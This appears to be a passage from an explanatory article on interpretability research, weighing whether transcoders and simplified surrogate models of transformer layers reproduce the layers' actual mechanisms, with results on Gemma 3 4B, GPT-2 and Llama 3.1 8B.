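In one case the paper describes, three relevant neurons are active when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red" and "ted". A transcoder the researchers trained has a feature that responds specifically to "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors approximates the feature's decoder vector with a cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the closest neuron alone. The transcoder seems to have separated out a meaning that no single neuron represents, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far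 the original model represents "red" or the word pairs as distinct features.

Their study has other limits. They tested mostly English text, and they measured how well transcoders match the sublayer under very small changes but not under larger interventions. All their readability scores come from language models, not human raters. They considered only strong neuron activations on single tokens, so a feature that depends on many weakly active neurons could look unrelated to the sublayer. In two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers were less similar to neurons. This fits the result of Lange and colleagues but doesn't show that those features are wrong.

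### Do small surrogates rediscover the original neurons?

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained ordinary dense surrogates with the same gated design as the eighteenth feed-forward sublayer of Gemma 3 4B. They varied only the number of hidden units and counted how many of the sublayer's 10,240 neurons had a close match in the surrogate. The last column assumes that each hidden unit can match only one neuron.

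| Hidden units in the surrogate | Original neurons with a match | Largest share possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 100% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 50% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 12.5% |

The widest surrogate explained 97.7% of the variance in the sublayer's output. The narrowest, an eighth as wide as the sublayer, still explained 84.8% while reproducing fewer than 1% of the sublayer's neurons. Even the full-width surrogate, which had enough units to copy every neuron, learned different units in place of more than a quarter of them.

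A narrower surrogate can approximate a neuron's effect without copying the neuron. For example, one neuron in the original sublayer responds to opening brackets around asides. No unit in the 2,560-unit surrogate has closely matching weights. Instead, several punctuation units, including one for dashes and one for commas and line breaks, together push the output in roughly the same direction as the neuron does, on the tokens where it responds. The dash unit also helps approximate several other original neurons.

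These results make it risky to use a small surrogate's hidden units as a guide to the layer's own. The dash unit, for example, is part of a fairly accurate surrogate but has no direct equivalent in the original layer.

### What happens on new inputs?

A surrogate that uses a different mechanism from the layer's may fail when the inputs change. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) by simplifying the attention in small transformers. They chose most of the simplifications to fit activations from the training data, so the problem is similar, although they didn't train separate networks to replace the attention sublayers.

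One of their models learned to match 20 types of brackets in sequences nested up to ten deep. They projected the queries and keys in its second layer onto the directions along which they varied most across 1,000 training sequences. With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

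Another simplification put all the attention on the highest-scoring position. The simplified model closely matched the original on new patterns but slightly outperformed it on sequences with deeper nesting. A researcher using it to predict the original's behaviour would have expected too few errors. A simplified model can therefore make the original look either better or worse than it is.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained to complete Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. After they simplified one attention head that seems to do this copying, the original and simplified models agreed on 75% of these predictions in Java but on as few as 61% in the other languages. They suggest this may be because the discarded directions vary little in the training data but matter more on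 unfamiliar inputs.

More recent tests of this kind are scarce. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear surrogate to a small neural network that predicts California house prices. He trained both on the middle 80% of the income distribution. The surrogate explained about 65% of the variance in the network's predictions there and in the richest 10%, but only 29% in the poorest 10%. So a surrogate can remain as accurate on some unfamiliar inputs and become much less accurate on others, and its score on familiar data doesn't show which. This is one study of a network with one hidden layer, so it is weak evidence of how often surrogates for transformer layers would fail.

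The closest test on transformers is by Yom Din and colleagues, who transferred linear maps between Wikipedia and news text. In GPT-2, this lowered agreement by a few percent. A more demanding test would be to fit a surrogate on Wikipedia, score it on computer code, and compare it with a surrogate of the same size fitted on code. If the one fitted on code did much better, the Wikipedia surrogate would have relied on patterns that don't carry over to code.

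### Fitting a surrogate to an untrained layer

Even a surrogate that transfers well may show little about what training taught the layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. This happened because the analysis had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. The paper argues that methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem, since many produce convincing results for networks with random weights. For example, a classifier given the activations of an untrained BERT could detect the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

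The paper recommends applying the same method to a network with the same architecture but random weights. For a surrogate study, this means randomising the layer's weights, recording its outputs for the same inputs, and fitting the same type of surrogate. Randomising the whole model is a different control because it also changes the layer's inputs. The paper also mentions comparing with partially trained models, which could show when in training a property appears.

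A calculation shows why this control matters for linear maps. Before training, the weights of a GPT-2 feed-forward sublayer typically have a standard deviation of 0.02. If its 768 inputs are independent with variance 1, the input $z$ to each hidden unit has a variance of $768 \times 0.02^2 \approx 0.31$. We can split GELU into two parts:

$$z\,\Phi(z) = \tfrac{1}{2} z + z\left(\Phi(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

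The second part is the same for $z$ and $-z$, so a linear function of $z$ can't predict any of it. For Gaussian inputs, the first part has a variance of about 0.077 and the second about 0.018. A linear map can therefore explain at most about $0.077/0.095 = 81\%$ of the unit's variance. The limit should be similar for the whole sublayer because its output weights are random.

Nine of the twelve ceilings that Whipp measured in trained GPT-2 are clearly lower than this. A ceiling of 0.8 alone would be poor evidence that training had made a sublayer simple. The low values in the middle of the model suggest that training made those sublayers less linear. Real activations are far from independent Gaussian numbers, so firm conclusions would require measuring the untrained ceiling on recorded inputs.

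An untrained layer computes a definite function, and a surrogate that fits the layer well does approximate that function. The good fit is therefore not a false result like the salmon's brain activity, but it would be a mistake to interpret the same score in a trained layer as a sign of learned structure. For transcoders, the comparison should also include readability, since sparse autoencoders applied to untrained transformers produced apparently interpretable features in earlier work cited in the paper.

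### What a surrogate can support without the same mechanism

Researchers can use a surrogate to answer some useful questions about a layer even if it doesn't share the layer's mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating any explanation as a surrogate for answering a stated set of causal questions. Researchers would specify the questions, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. An explanation that gives correct answers to those questions is useful even if other explanations would do equally well.

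In the example with two equal coordinates, $g_3$ correctly predicts the effect of raising both numbers from 1 to 2, but not the effect of changing only one. The surrogate therefore supports a causal claim about joint changes, even though the layer doesn't average its inputs. Similarly, someone who wants to compress a model needs to know how replacing the layer with the surrogate changes the model's predictions, and the replacement test measures this for the kind of text tested.

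Researchers disagree about whether a surrogate's mechanism matters if its predictions are right. In a discussion of the work by Lange and colleagues, one reader argued that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. A member of the team replied that repeated addition and the method taught in school both multiply correctly but are different procedures. Olah is more concerned about mechanism because he hopes interpretability will produce explanations people can trust in unfamiliar situations. Good predictions on tested inputs aren't enough for that, since the situations that matter most may be ones nobody has tested.

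Earlier work had found 28 neurons in one sublayer of Llama 3.1 8B that are important for addition. Zeroing them lowers accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the output. When they subtracted these features' contributions from the original sublayer's output, accuracy fell to 30.6%. This intervention supports the limited claim that the features identify directions the model needs for addition, regardless of how the sublayer computes them.

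The role of the individual features is less clear. Removing only the 63 that closely match neurons lowered accuracy to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy far more than the two separate results would suggest, so the 24 may matter when the 63 are missing. This would happen if the two groups carried overlapping information.
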